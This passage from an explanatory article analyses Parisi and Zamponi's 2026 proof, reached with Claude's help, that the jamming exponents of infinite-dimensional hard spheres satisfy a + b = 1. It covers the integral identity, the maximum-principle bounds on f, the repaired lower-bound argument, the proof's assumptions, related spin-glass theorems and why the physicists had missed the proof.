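Lξ = (c/2) ξ″ + (b − cH) tξ′ − (c²/2) J′ξ′

In this notation, the integral identity for a general test function and the equation for f become

∫ p₁ [Lξ + (b − a) ξ] dt = 0

Lf = −c f(1 − f)

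The same combination L appears in both. Here p₁ describes how a crowd of random walkers spreads and drifts. Moving the derivatives from p₁ to ξ gives the matching rule for quantities averaged over the crowd, and f satisfies that rule except for the extra term −c f(1 − f).

Suppose now that ξ is any function of f, written G(f). By the chain rule,

LG(f) = G′(f) Lf + (c/2) G″(f)(f′)²

where the primes on G denote derivatives with respect to f. The terms in J′f′ and tf′ are contained in Lf, so they disappear for every choice of G, and the general result is

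∫ p₁ [(c/2) G″(f)(f′)² − c G′(f) f(1 − f) + (b − a) G(f)] dt = 0

The stability condition, not the cancellations, therefore singles out f(1 − f). That condition contains the integral D, in which (f′)² is multiplied only by p₁. G″ must be constant to produce D alone, so G must be quadratic in f. G must also vanish at f = 0 and f = 1 for the integrals to converge. Up to a constant factor, f(1 − f) is the only quadratic function that does.

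If G is the cubic f²(1 − f), the cancellations still occur and the resulting identity still holds, but it includes the integrals of p₁ f(f′)² and p₁ f³(1 − f). The stability condition involves neither integral, so they cannot be eliminated to isolate a + b.

D and N appear exactly in the combination D − 2N because the new test function contains the same square that leads to the stability condition. Charbonneau and colleagues obtained that condition by differentiating an integral that contains F², the two-variable version of f². The test function contains f² because f(1 − f) = f − f². Its −f² part gives −c(D − 2N), and its f part gives −cK. The remaining term, (b − a)f(1 − f), gives (b − a)K.

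Neither f nor f² would be a valid test function alone, because both approach 1 on the far left, where p₁ grows. Their difference vanishes there. Someone working backwards from a + b = 1, as Claude said it had done, could reach f(1 − f) by starting with the square in the stability condition and subtracting whatever makes the integral converge.

### The sum at other values of c

When K is positive, the identity also shows how far the sum is from 1 at any c:

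a + b − 1 = c(2N − D)/K

The formula shows why a and 1 − b cross exactly where N/D reaches 1/2. The sum a + b is below 1 when N/D is less than 1/2, above 1 when N/D is greater, and equal to 1 only when the two conditions meet. At c = 0.5, where a + b exceeds 1 by 0.1 to 0.14, 2N must exceed D by roughly a quarter of K.

Parisi and Zamponi point out that the relation a = (1 − c)/2 does not directly determine c; the marginal stability condition is still needed for that. But the relation does simplify the computation of c. A program can calculate a(c) from the linear equation and find where it equals (1 − c)/2, without evaluating N or D. This must give the same c as the marginal stability condition, so comparing the two results is also a sensitive test of the numerical code.

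The derivation does not require p₁ to be positive. It uses only the linear equation and the power laws at the two ends, so it applies to every eigenvalue a, including those whose p₁ changes sign. This explains the unpublished check on a solution with one change of sign. The conclusion holds for such a solution only if its K is not zero, which Parisi and Zamponi consider likely but do not prove.

### The condition on K

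In the physical solution, p₁ is positive, so the sign of K depends on f(1 − f), which is positive wherever f lies strictly between 0 and 1. Numerical solutions stay in that range, so K is positive for them.

An analytic proof cannot rely on this observation, because the equation for J also has solutions in which f falls below zero. Where that happens, f(1 − f) is negative, and the negative part of the integral could cancel the positive part, just as the two halves of ∫tp dt cancel when p is even. The identity would then hold without determining a + b. Completing the proof requires showing that f stays between 0 and 1 for the physical solution.

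## The error in the first proof and how it was repaired

To complete the proof, Parisi and Zamponi needed to show that K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt is positive. This holds if f stays between 0 and 1 and p₁ is positive.

A short argument shows that f cannot exceed 1. The reversed version, which seems to show that f cannot fall below 0, contains a sign error. Parisi and Zamponi explain in their preprint why it fails.

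Parisi and Zamponi do not say which inconsistencies they found in Claude's early version, and Physics World mentions only "minor mathematical errors". The false lower bound is the most likely candidate, since it is the only failed argument the preprint discusses, but this is an inference from the text.

### Why f cannot exceed 1

The upper bound comes from the maximum principle, which limits the solution of a differential equation by examining only its highest point. At the top of a smooth hill in the graph of f, the slope f′ is zero and the second derivative f″ is zero or negative. If the equation implies that f″ is positive there, the graph cannot have such a hill.

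For example, once the temperature has settled in a metal rod with no heat source inside it, no point in the middle can be hotter than both ends. A hot spot there would lose heat in both directions.

The equation for f is

(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cH) t f′

Since f tends to 1 on the far left and to 0 on the far right, it can exceed 1 only by reaching a highest value at some finite t. At that point f′ = 0, so the last two terms vanish and

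f″ = −2f(1 − f)

Suppose the highest value of f is 1.1. Then at that peak f″ = −2 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = 0.22. This is positive, so the curve bends upwards at its peak, which is impossible. Any other value above 1 gives the same contradiction. The argument also holds for a peak at t = 0, because f″ is continuous there despite the step in H. So f never exceeds 1.

### Why the mirror argument fails

Now suppose f dips below zero and its lowest value is −0.1. The slope there is again zero, so the equation gives f″ = −2 × (−0.1) × 1.1 = 0.22. This is the same value as before, but a curve should bend upwards at its lowest point, so there is no contradiction and the argument does not rule out this case.

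The error is easy to make because −2f(1 − f) is negative for f between 0 and 1. At the curve's minimum, however, f is negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the expression is positive. Anyone who assumes it is still negative there will wrongly conclude that the curve bends downwards at its minimum, which would be a contradiction.

The asymmetry comes from how diffusion and growth combine where f is level. There the equation reduces to f″ + 2f(1 − f) = 0, so the two terms must cancel. The diffusion term, f″, lowers peaks and raises troughs. The growth term, 2f(1 − f), raises f when it lies between 0 and 1 and lowers it when it lies outside that range. At a peak above 1, both terms lower f, so they cannot cancel. At a trough below 0, diffusion raises f while growth lowers it, so they can.

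Correcting the sign therefore does not repair the argument. If f is close to zero and the drift terms are left out, the equation becomes f″ = −2f, which describes a weight on a spring, and its solutions oscillate through zero. Whether the real f does so depends on the drift and on the behaviour at both ends of the line, so examining a single trough is not enough to decide it.

### One solution or many

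Parisi and Zamponi give a stronger reason for trying a different argument. They state that the equation for J has a "discrete family" of solutions with the required limits, and that f is negative somewhere in all but one of them. If this were true, an argument that uses only the equation and its limits could not show that f stays above zero, because it would apply equally to the solutions where f is negative somewhere.

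But the family does not exist. Charbonneau and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the shooting method "leads to a unique solution for each value of c", and the maximum principle shows that they were right.

Take two solutions J₁ and J₂ with the same c and the same limits, and let E = J₁ − J₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the step H and leaves

(c/2) E″ = (−b + cH) t E′ + E + (c²/4)(J₁′ + J₂′) E′

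E tends to zero at both ends, so if it were positive anywhere, it would have a positive maximum. At that maximum E′ = 0, so (c/2)E″ = E > 0 and the curve would bend upwards, which is impossible at a maximum. E is therefore never positive. Exchanging J₁ and J₂ shows that it is never negative either, so the two solutions are the same.

The claim about J may come from confusing its equation with the linear equation for p₁, which can have several solutions that differ in how often p₁ changes sign. Whoever first wrote the claim, the physicists missed the error when they checked the draft. The theorem does not depend on the claim, because a proof that selects the right solution from a family still works when the family has only one member. Without the claim, the stated reason for leaving the equation for J no longer holds, but the lower bound still needs a proof.

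### Returning to two variables

The repair in the preprint goes back to the full equations of the 2014 theory, before the level y of the hierarchy and the gap h merge into the single variable t. There the counterpart of f is

F(y, h) = H(h) − γ(y) ĵ″(y, h)

Unlike f, this function has a known starting value. The theory gives ĵ at the tightest level, y = 1/m, and an equation determines ĵ at every wider level. One can therefore check that F lies between 0 and 1 at the tightest level, then ask whether it can leave that range at any wider level.

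To follow F from the tightest clusters outwards, let τ = 1/m − y, which plays the part of time and grows as y falls. Let g = −dγ/dy, which is positive because γ shrinks as y grows. Differentiating the definition of F and using the equation for ĵ gives

∂F/∂τ = (g/2y) F″ + g (ĵ′ − hH/γ) F′ + (g/γ) F(1 − F)

where primes denote derivatives with respect to h.

The last term comes from the same algebra that produced f(1 − f) in the equation for f. The step again drops out of this term because two hard spheres either overlap or do not, so H is 0 or 1 everywhere.

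### Growth and spread

Equations of this type are called Fisher–KPP equations. Ronald Fisher used one in 1937 to describe how an advantageous gene spreads through a population, and Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov studied the same kind of equation that year.

Suppose that F is the density of rabbits along a road, measured as a share of what the land can feed, so 0 means no rabbits and 1 means the land is full. The term with F″ describes rabbits wandering at random, which spreads them from crowded stretches to emptier ones. The term with F′ moves the whole population along the road. The term F(1 − F) describes births minus deaths. It is 0.09 when the land is a tenth full, rises to 0.25 when it is half full, and returns to 0 when it is full.

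The hard-sphere problem starts with the left half of the road full and the right half empty, because in the jamming limit ĵ is zero at the tightest level and F equals the step H(h). As τ grows, wandering blurs the boundary and growth fills the thinly occupied stretch just beyond it.

At finite pressure, the starting F is smoother and still satisfies the bounds. Charbonneau and colleagues give a formula for ĵ at the tightest level in this case. Differentiating it twice shows that F starts as one minus the variance of a standard bell curve with everything below a cutoff removed, where the cutoff depends on h. Removing one side of the curve reduces its variance from 1 but cannot make it negative, so F starts between 0 and 1. At h = 0, half the curve remains and F is 2/π, or about 0.64.

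### Why F cannot cross either bound

A rabbit population that starts this way cannot become negative, because where there are no rabbits, none can die or leave, and neighbours can only wander in. It also cannot exceed 1, the most the land can feed, because growth stops at that level and rabbits can then only wander out to emptier land.

The equation expresses both facts. When F first touches 0 at some point, it is zero or positive everywhere else, so the point is a minimum, where F′ = 0 and F″ is zero or positive. The growth term is zero because F is zero, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero or positive and F is not decreasing there. If F touches 1 from below, the point is a maximum, where F″ is zero or negative. The growth term is again zero, so F is not increasing there.

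The failed argument had to start from a trough already below zero, because the equation for f has no time in it. At such a trough, growth pulls downwards and can hold the trough in place. The new argument follows F as it evolves, so it can examine F at the moment it reaches zero, when the growth term has no effect. It depends on the starting values, because if F began at −0.1 somewhere, growth would push it further down, and diffusion might not be strong enough to bring it back.

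"Not decreasing" is slightly too weak for a proof, because a quantity can have zero speed at one moment and move down the next. Parisi and Zamponi only sketch the remedy and refer to textbooks for the details. The usual method is to place a barrier slightly below zero and let it sink faster than growth could push F down. At a first contact, F would have to be falling at least as fast as the barrier, which the equation does not allow. The barrier can start arbitrarily close to zero, so F can never become negative. A barrier slightly above 1 gives the upper bound. The method also requires F to keep its limits of 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right, so that any first contact happens at a finite h.

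F therefore stays between 0 and 1 at every level. If F approaches f at large y, as the scaling theory assumes, then f also lies between 0 and 1.

### A shorter proof from the equation for J

The lower bound also follows from the equation for J alone, by an argument that uses J and its slope instead of a trough of f. This argument is not in the preprint.

At any point where J is level, the equation reduces to (c/2)J″ = J − H. J stays between 0 and 1, because J″ would have the wrong sign at a minimum below 0 or a maximum above 1. To the right of t = 0, where H = 0, any level point must then be a minimum. J cannot rise there, because it would need a maximum before it could fall to its limit of 0. To the left, any level point must be a maximum, so J cannot rise there either, because it would first have to pass through a minimum. J′ is therefore zero or negative everywhere.

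Now use the equation in the form

f = (−b + cH) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)²

The first term on the right, −b t J′, is nonnegative because t is positive and J′ is at most zero. The other two terms are also nonnegative, so f is at least zero.

On the left, the first term is −(b − c) t J′. Since t and J′ both have a negative sign there, this term can lower f, and one has to show that J outweighs it. The upper bound helps. Because f is at most 1, J″ = 2(f − 1)/c is zero or negative, so the curve of J bends downwards and lies below each of its tangents. Extending the tangent at t as far as the origin gives J(0) ≤ J(t) − tJ′(t), or

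J(t) ≥ J(0) + t J′(t)

Inserting this into the formula for f, and using 1 − b + c = b, gives

f ≥ J(0) + b t J′ + (c²/4)(J′)²

Every term on the right-hand side is zero or positive. Hence f stays between 0 and 1 on the whole line.

This argument uses only the upper bound, the equation for J and its limits, so it does not need F to approach f. It also confirms that the supposed solutions with a negative f cannot exist. The two-variable argument still has some value because it covers every level of the hierarchy, not just the region near jamming, but it is not needed to prove a + b = 1.

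### Who supplied what

Most of the material for the repair came from the 2014 theory. Charbonneau and colleagues had already written down the equation for ĵ and its starting value. They had also used F, with the opposite sign, to derive the marginal-stability condition. The 2026 preprint adds the observation that F obeys its own population-growth equation, and the comparison argument showing that F stays between 0 and 1.

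Parisi and Zamponi do not say who proposed going back to two variables. Either of them could naturally have suggested it, since they had worked with these equations for more than a decade, and a model given only the equations for J and p₁ would have had to get the older ones from somewhere. But they also write that the model corrected the inconsistencies "by itself", which suggests that the physicists found the faults and Claude found the repairs. They do not say whether they hinted at a method when they raised the objection, so the deposited conversations are better evidence on this point.

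Claude also caught an error of Parisi's, a mistyped equation. A flawed proof of a lower bound is harder to catch than such a typing error, because if the bound is true, it agrees with every numerical test. Somebody has to read the proof line by line to find the error.

Physics World called the errors minor, which is fair to the central idea. The identity between K, N and D does not use the sign of f, and it would have held even if the argument about K was wrong. But without a proof of the lower bound, Claude would have proved only that a + b = 1 provided K is not zero, with numerical evidence alone that K is not zero.

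### The sign of p₁

The physical p₁ comes from a density, so it cannot be negative. Parisi and Zamponi also rule out its being zero anywhere.

If p₁ touched zero at a finite point without becoming negative, it would have a minimum there, so its slope would also be zero. The equation for p₁ is linear and of second order, so the value and slope at one point determine the whole solution. If both were zero, p₁ would be zero everywhere. But p₁ grows as a power of |t| on the far left and is positive on the far right, so it must be strictly positive.

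The argument needs a separate check at t = 0, because the equation for p₁ contains both the step H and the jump in J″. As t increases through 0, the term −cH p₁ increases by c p₁ and the term −(c²/2) p₁J″ decreases by the same amount. The jumps cancel, so p₁″ is continuous and the argument also holds at t = 0.

Finally, f must lie strictly between 0 and 1 somewhere, or f(1 − f) would be zero everywhere. Since f is continuous and goes from 1 to 0, it passes through 1/2, where f(1 − f) is 1/4, and it stays strictly between 0 and 1 near that point. Parisi and Zamponi describe f as decreasing monotonically from 1 to 0, but this step needs only continuity.

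The product p₁ f(1 − f) is positive on that stretch and nonnegative everywhere else, so K > 0 and a + b = 1.

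## What the published proof establishes and what it assumes

With K positive, the argument from the scaling equations to a + b = 1 is complete. Parisi and Zamponi state the result for "the physical branch", meaning the solution J for which f stays between 0 and 1. The theorem, with its conditions, is as follows.

Let c lie between 0 and 1, let b = (1 + c)/2, and let J solve the non-linear equation with limits 1 and 0. Let p₁ be a positive solution of the linear equation with eigenvalue a. Suppose p₁ grows as |t|^θ on the far left and falls as t^(−α) on the far right, where θ = (c − a)/(b − c) and α = a/b are both positive. If N/D = 1/2, then a + b = 1.

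The equation for J has only one solution with these limits, so the words "on the physical branch" are unnecessary. The theorem also covers every c that satisfies N/D = 1/2, so it would still hold if someone found another such value besides 0.41574.

The preprint is dated 2 June 2026. The journal version has the same title, and Live Science cites it as *Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment*, volume 2026, issue 7, article 073301. Live Science and Physics World both reported on the journal version, and neither mentions any change to the theorem from the preprint.

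The theorem reduces the three physical exponents to functions of one number:

α = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

θ = (3c − 1)/(1 − c)

κ = 1 + c

The proof does not give the value c = 0.41574, which still has to be computed numerically, and nobody has given a closed formula for it. Some bounds follow without numerical work. Because θ has to be positive, c must exceed 1/3, so α is below 1/2 and κ is above 4/3.

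### From one kind of marginality to the other

Wyart had to assume that packings saturate his stability bound to get an equality from it. The physical gain is that this assumption is no longer needed in infinitely many dimensions, because both of Wyart's relations now follow from the vanishing replicon through a + b = 1. Franz and colleagues had reached a + b = 1 in 2017, but only through the jammed phase.

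Parisi and Zamponi write that their result shows the "equivalence" of phase-space and mechanical marginal stability. That word is too strong, because they prove only that the first implies the exponent relations of the second. They list the converse as an open problem, asking whether full replica symmetry breaking can be derived from the assumption that a packing in infinitely many dimensions is mechanically marginal.

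A small part of the converse holds. If c is left free in the scaling equations and Wyart's α = 1/(2 + θ) replaces marginal stability, then a + b = 1, and the identity c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K gives D = 2N. Within these equations, the mechanical relation therefore selects the same c as the replica condition. But the equations already contain the continuous hierarchy, which a full converse would have to derive. Also, D = 2N shows only that the replicon stays the same from one level to the next near jamming, not that it is zero.

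A full converse would also have to assume more than the number of contacts. The altered perceptron that Franz and Parisi studied in 2015 was isostatic at jamming, yet its replica symmetry never broke. Perhaps a saturated stability bound would be enough, but nobody has shown this.

The agreement is also limited to exponents. Mechanical marginality is a property of a contact network's soft motions, which the proof does not calculate.

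The theorem also does not apply in two or three dimensions, where Wyart's equality still depends on saturation. In *Jamming below upper critical dimension*, Ikeda (2020) infers from simulations that the upper critical dimension, above which mean-field exponents are exact, is two or lower. If he is right, α and θ in a real packing obey the relation because they equal the infinite-dimensional values. The proof concerns infinite dimensions, so it does not strengthen the numerical evidence that the values are equal.

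### What the proof takes as given

Everything before the scaling equations comes from the 2014 theory, as Parisi and Zamponi acknowledge. Three of their assumptions matter for the claim about spheres.

The proof assumes that the hierarchy exists as a function γ(y) that satisfies the theory's self-consistency equation. Numerical solutions with 100 levels look convincing, but nobody has proved that a continuous solution exists or that there is only one. Existence matters because the argument for marginal stability works only for a continuous hierarchy. If γ had flat stretches arbitrarily far up the hierarchy, N/D = 1/2 would not follow, and the proof would lose its last step. Uniqueness matters less, because a second profile with the same kind of scaling regime would lead to the same equations for J and p₁, and so to the same relation.

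An older, more basic question is whether letting the number of copies go to zero gives the right answer. Mathematicians have confirmed by other means that it does for some models. Physicists presume that it also does for hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions.

The second assumption is that the scaling regime has the power laws and the single matching region of the 2014 theory. Parisi and Zamponi would like to see these derived as a proper expansion at large y. A logarithm multiplying one of the power laws, or another region between the known ones, could add terms to the equations for J and p₁. The numerical check went up to y = 10,000 and agrees with the assumed form. It is weaker evidence against logarithms, because ln y only doubles between y = 100 and y = 10,000.

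Finally, they assume that the scaling limit is attained, meaning that F(y, h) approaches a function f(t) as y grows. The shorter proof of the lower bound on f makes this assumption unnecessary for the theorem, but the claim about spheres still depends on it. Without the limit, f would solve an equation with no established connection to a packing.

The theorem stated at the start of this section is therefore ordinary mathematics. The preprint treats some details briefly, such as the rate at which f approaches its limits, but an analyst could fill them in by standard methods. The claim that the jamming exponents of infinite-dimensional hard spheres satisfy a + b = 1, however, is a result of theoretical physics. It is exact in the physicists' sense, meaning that the derivation neglects no term without a reason, but it depends on steps that nobody has proved.

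In Physics World, Zamponi described the infinite-dimensional theory as "more abstract but mathematically rigorous" and contrasted it with Wyart's, which "relies nevertheless on some assumptions", but both theories rely on assumptions. The preprint is more careful and describes "a fully rigorous construction in the mathematical sense" as beyond its scope.

### How far mathematicians have come with spin glasses

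For that construction, Parisi and Zamponi point to work on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the standard model of a spin glass. It has N magnets that each point up or down, and a random number drawn from a bell curve sets the coupling between each pair. The overlap of two copies of the system is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Parisi's solution describes the overlaps by a probability distribution, the Parisi measure, which minimises a formula for the free energy. Full replica symmetry breaking means the possible overlaps fill an interval.

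Guerra proved that Parisi's formula bounds the free energy from one side, and Talagrand proved the matching bound from the other. Dmitry Panchenko extended the formula to a wider class of models. He also proved that overlaps have a tree structure whenever they satisfy a known set of identities. Antonio Auffinger and Wei-Kuo Chen showed that only one measure minimises the formula.

Parisi and Zamponi credit Talagrand and Panchenko with rigorously proving that the spin-glass counterpart of γ(y) exists. This slightly overstates what had been proved by June 2026. Talagrand and Panchenko established the formula but not the form of the minimising measure, which might have had gaps or even consisted of a finite number of separate overlaps. Zhou had excluded this at zero magnetic field, but only for temperatures just below the transition.

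In July, the mathematician Patrick Lopatto (2026) covered the rest of the low-temperature phase in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. He proved that at zero field and every temperature below the transition, the overlaps fill an interval from 0 to some largest value. The overlap measure has a smooth density below the largest value and more than 41 per cent of its weight at that value.

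The proof rules out gaps between the overlaps that occur. Suppose that the overlaps q₁ and q₂ occur but nothing between them does. Let v(q) be the variance of a magnet's average direction among the clusters at level q of the hierarchy. For the measure to minimise Parisi's formula, v(q) must equal q at every overlap that occurs, and the slope of v there must be at most 1. Across the gap, v then rises by q₂ − q₁, so its slope averages 1. The slope must therefore either exceed 1 somewhere in the gap or equal 1 throughout. Lopatto rules out both cases by showing that the slope in a gap can only fall and then rise, so its highest value is at one of the ends, where it is at most 1.

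Once there are no gaps, v(q) = q over the whole interval and the slope is exactly 1. Lopatto calls this the rigorous form of what physicists mean by marginal stability. Differentiating the condition expresses the measure as a ratio of two averages, one of a squared third derivative and the other of a cubed second derivative. In the theory of spheres, differentiating the replicon condition gives the ratio N/D in the same way. There f′ is a third derivative and f a second derivative, up to sign and scale, so D contains the squared third derivative and N contains the cubed second derivative as −f³.

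For spheres, the missing theorem would have to exclude flat stretches of γ(y), much as Lopatto excluded gaps. Two further results come closer to the conditions of jamming. Hong-Bin Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, used Lopatto's theorem to show that the largest overlap tends to 1 as the temperature goes to zero, where the overlaps fill the whole range from 0 to 1. Jamming is a similar limit, because the cages shrink to nothing and copies in the same cage become identical. Zhou also studied models in which magnets interact in groups of three or more. When these models are cooled at zero field, replica symmetry breaks first in one step and then fully. Hard spheres under compression follow the same order when they become a glass and then pass through the Gardner transition.

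With a magnetic field, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model can stay replica symmetric at low temperature. In April, *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026) confirmed the boundary that de Almeida and Thouless had predicted in 1978. In October, Lopatto proved in *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026) that the overlaps again fill an interval beyond this boundary. The smallest overlap there is above zero and has positive weight.

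It is hard to say how much of this will carry over. Guerra's method compares systems by gradually changing their random couplings, but a box of spheres has no random couplings. Its only disorder is in how the spheres are arranged. The perceptron may be an easier place to start because its obstacles, like the couplings of a spin glass, are random and fixed in advance.

### Checks by others

The physicists who call Claude's solution "essentially correct" in Lee's headline are Parisi and Zamponi, not independent reviewers. The phrase refers to the idea in Claude's first answer. As of early December 2026, no one else appears to have published a check of the proof, a correction or a critical comment on its mathematics.

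There does not seem to be a computer-checked version either. Bucci wrote in June that the strongest constraint on a mathematical argument is to translate it into a formal language and verify it mechanically. The theorem about the scaling equations would suit this, since it needs little beyond calculus and a few facts about differential equations. A proof assistant would have rejected the preprint's claim that the equation for J has a whole family of solutions. Checking that the equations describe spheres would first require someone to formalise and prove the 2014 theory as well.

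The lack of a formal check is not very worrying for the central identity, because its proof takes only about a page of algebra. The assumptions behind the equations deserve more attention, but follow-up work so far has not examined them. Zamponi told Physics World that he is now applying the same way of working to random sequential addition, in which spheres land one by one at random positions and never move again. This process lacks the collective rearrangements of jamming, so the project will not test a + b = 1.

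## Why the physicists had not seen the proof

The central argument of the proof takes about a page of algebra, and Parisi and Zamponi had known the equations behind it for more than a decade. At the end of their preprint they ask why they missed it, and begin their answer with "Difficult to say". They had expected a deep, hidden relation linking p₁ directly to J, and had "not even tried" Claude's approach. They add that the approach's simplicity is hard to see because so many terms have to cancel.

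### The search for something deeper

The physicists had reason to hope for a direct relation between J and p₁, because J appears in the equation for p₁ and both functions describe the same narrow region around zero gap. A formula for p₁ in terms of J would also have given a, which can be found from the behaviour of p₁ at either end. Such formulas exist for some simpler problems, where differentiating the solution of a non-linear equation gives a solution of a related linear one.

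The agreement with Wyart's results strengthened the expectation of a deeper explanation. Zamponi told Physics World that they had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a "deeply hidden structural symmetry". The press statement that Lee quotes also describes researchers as convinced that a deeper structure lay behind the sum.

Parisi had expressed a similar expectation about mathematics in general. In *Gradini che non finiscono mai* (Parisi and Paterlini, 2022), a book about his everyday life, he imagines a very complicated expression that turns out to be zero after fifty pages of algebra. Unless someone designed the exercise that way, he says, there must be a reason for the zero and a shorter way to reach it. He adds that a computer could spend a year on the algebra and find the result without showing anyone why it is true.

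The passage fits this case well, although it is not about jamming. The quantity a + b − 1 came out to zero after a long calculation, and there was a shorter way to get that result. But Parisi's rule doesn't indicate where to look for a shorter way, and a short calculation does not always provide the insight he wanted.

### How simple the proof is

The method is simple. Parisi and Zamponi write that the general identity for a test function follows "trivially" from integration by parts. Physicists use the same technique in quantum mechanics, for example to relate a particle's average kinetic energy to the forces on it.

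Choosing the test function is harder. For someone who suspects a direct relation between p₁ and J, an obvious first choice is J′. It vanishes fast enough at both ends, and the equation for J supplies its higher derivatives. Multiplying the equation for p₁ by J′ and integrating gives

p₁(0) = −∫ p₁ (1 − a + cH) J′ dt

where p₁(0) comes from the jump in J″ at t = 0. This identity is correct and does connect p₁ with J. But it contains neither N nor D, so the marginal-stability condition cannot turn it into a statement about a + b. A physicist who tried J′ first could easily have concluded that the method led nowhere.

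The cancellations that f(1 − f) produces are easy to follow when everything is written in terms of f. In terms of J, the same calculation involves derivatives up to the fourth order, and nothing indicates beforehand that they will disappear.

Proving that K is positive took more work. Parisi and Zamponi call it the "only tricky point", though some of the difficulty came from their route through two variables. This difficulty does not explain the twelve-year delay. Numerical solutions already showed f between 0 and 1, so the identity alone would have given physicists a convincing reason for the sum.

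### A shorter route from the 2014 equations

The physicists came close to a proof in 2014, when Charbonneau and colleagues derived the marginal-stability condition by differentiating the integral of e^h P̂ F² with respect to y. The same calculation with F in place of F² leads to a + b = 1. The preprint does not include this derivation.

Let G be any smooth function of F that vanishes at F = 0, and let g = −dγ/dy. The equations for P̂ and F give

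d/dy ∫ e^h P̂ G(F) dh = g ∫ e^h P̂ [G″(F)(F′)²/(2y) − G′(F) F(1 − F)/γ] dh

where the primes on G denote derivatives with respect to F, and the prime on F a derivative with respect to h.

If G = F², marginal stability makes the left side zero, and the result is the condition that becomes N/D = 1/2. If G = F, then G″ is zero and only one term remains:

d/dy ∫ e^h P̂ F dh = −(g/γ) Q, with Q = ∫ e^h P̂ F(1 − F) dh

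Q is the integral of e^h P̂ F minus the integral of e^h P̂ F². Marginal stability keeps the second integral constant, so Q changes at the same rate as the first:

dQ/dy = −(g/γ) Q = (Q/γ) dγ/dy

Q and γ therefore always change by the same percentage, and Q/γ is constant throughout the hierarchy.

Comparing powers of y gives the relation between the exponents. Only the matching region contributes to Q, and there the density grows as y^a while the width shrinks as y^(−b), so Q is proportional to K y^(a−b). Since γ is proportional to y^(−c), the ratio Q/γ can be constant with nonzero K only if b − a = c. Substituting c = 2b − 1 gives a + b = 1. Franz and colleagues had found the same equation, b − a = c, by matching two regimes in the jammed phase.

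F is close to 1 for pairs of spheres that press on each other and close to 0 for pairs that miss, so Q is a weighted count of the pairs between these two cases. When y increases tenfold, this count and γ both fall by a factor of about 2.6.

This comes closer than the published algebra to the kind of reason Parisi wanted. Physicists often find a symmetry behind a quantity that stays constant, so it was sensible to look for one, but this calculation does not need one. The calculation still relies on the 2014 theory's scaling regime and on K being nonzero.

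### The solution with one node

Parisi and Zamponi also had a clue in their unpublished check of the sum for a p₁ with one node, a point where the function crosses zero.

This was a demanding test because the one-node solution can satisfy N/D = 1/2 and a + b = 1 together only at a different c from the positive solution, with different values of a and b. At a given c, each additional node lowers the eigenvalue a. The positive solution has a + b = 1 at c = 0.41574, so the one-node solution must have a smaller sum there. The preprint does not give the one-node values of a, b and c.

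The new identity accounts for the result as long as K is not zero, but a node can make K zero. In the limit of small c, the one-node solution is p₁ = t, and the positive and negative halves of K cancel exactly. The theory excludes this example because α must be positive, and here α = −1.

A p₁ with a node is negative on one side of it, so it cannot be a density of gaps and corresponds to no packing. An explanation based on contacts and forces would not cover this case. The clue therefore weakened the case for new physical concepts, and could have pointed the physicists earlier towards a property shared by all solutions of the linear equation. Test functions are a standard way to find such properties.

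The physicists could also have explored the clue numerically, by computing a + b − 1 and 2N − D at many values of c. They would have seen that, for each solution, both quantities change sign at the same value of c. This would have suggested looking at the ratio (2N − D)/(a + b − 1). Doubling p₁ doubles this ratio, so a natural guess is that the ratio is an integral of p₁ times some function of t. The ratio is K/c, and the function is f(1 − f)/c. The physicists would still have needed some guesswork to find that function, but they could have used the one-node solution as a second test of each guess.

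All this is easier to see in hindsight. The physicists were looking for a hidden relation between J and every solution of the linear equation. Such a relation would also have explained the check, so the check did not rule it out. They never published the check, so it could not help anyone else.

### Why Claude found it

Zamponi concedes to Live Science that a pure mathematician working full time on such equations "might have spotted the solution". He counts this in Claude's favour, because the model gave the two physicists immediate access to formal skills "just outside our usual domain".

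That describes the positivity argument better than it describes the key step. Every theoretical physicist knows integration by parts, and the 2014 paper had already used it on the same functions. A specialist's advantage would have been habit, since someone who studies differential equations every day might try a test function before looking for a hidden symmetry. Claude may have acquired a similar habit from its training data, as Bucci suggests in describing how a model can apply familiar moves to a new problem.

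Lee also cites the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin, who says that AI is good at searching the literature and noticing patterns that people have missed. Lee thinks something similar happened here. The proof uses familiar parts, but there is no evidence that Claude found this identity in an existing paper.

A lack of patience with long algebra is a weaker explanation, because the 2014 paper has more than 200 numbered equations and people who could complete it would not have given up over one more page. It is more plausible that they lacked patience with failed attempts. Working through a test function by hand may take an hour, and most choices fail, while a model can try many in a few minutes. However, the speed of Claude's first answer does not show how many it tried.

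The best-supported explanation is that the physicists' expectations led them away from the right method. They say so themselves, and their account fits with how ordinary the proof's technique is and how close they came in 2014. But it is still a recollection, and it explains why they missed the proof better than it explains why Claude found it. Claude may have benefited from not sharing their expectations, but it also had the advantage of being asked directly to prove that a + b = 1, just after working through all the equations the proof needs.

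It is also possible that hardly anyone had tried. The equations appeared in the ninth section of the third paper in a technical series, where few pure mathematicians would have come across them. After 2017, physicists who knew the matching argument had less reason to look for another. The press statement says that researchers searched for years, but not how many there were or how much time they spent. If the serious attempts were few, the long delay is weak evidence of how hard the proof was to find.

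The evidence does not show whether broad training, rapid trial and error, or a lack of earlier attempts best explains why Claude found the proof and the physicists had not. A useful experiment would be to give Opus 4.7 the same equations many times and, in half of the trials, tell it that experts suspect a deep direct relation between p₁ and J. A lower success rate with the hint would show that such an expectation can mislead a model too. Newer models would be less suitable because their training data may include the published proof.

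The jamming problem was already fully specified, and Zamponi's next project suggests that this mattered too. He told Live Science that in his work on random sequential addition, AI greatly speeds up coding, but he has had to supply "the vast majority of the conceptual ideas".

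## Credit, press coverage and comparison with other AI results of 2026

Both physicists credit Claude with the central idea of the proof. Their accounts differ on how much their own guidance mattered, and the press exaggerated the difference.

### Who did what

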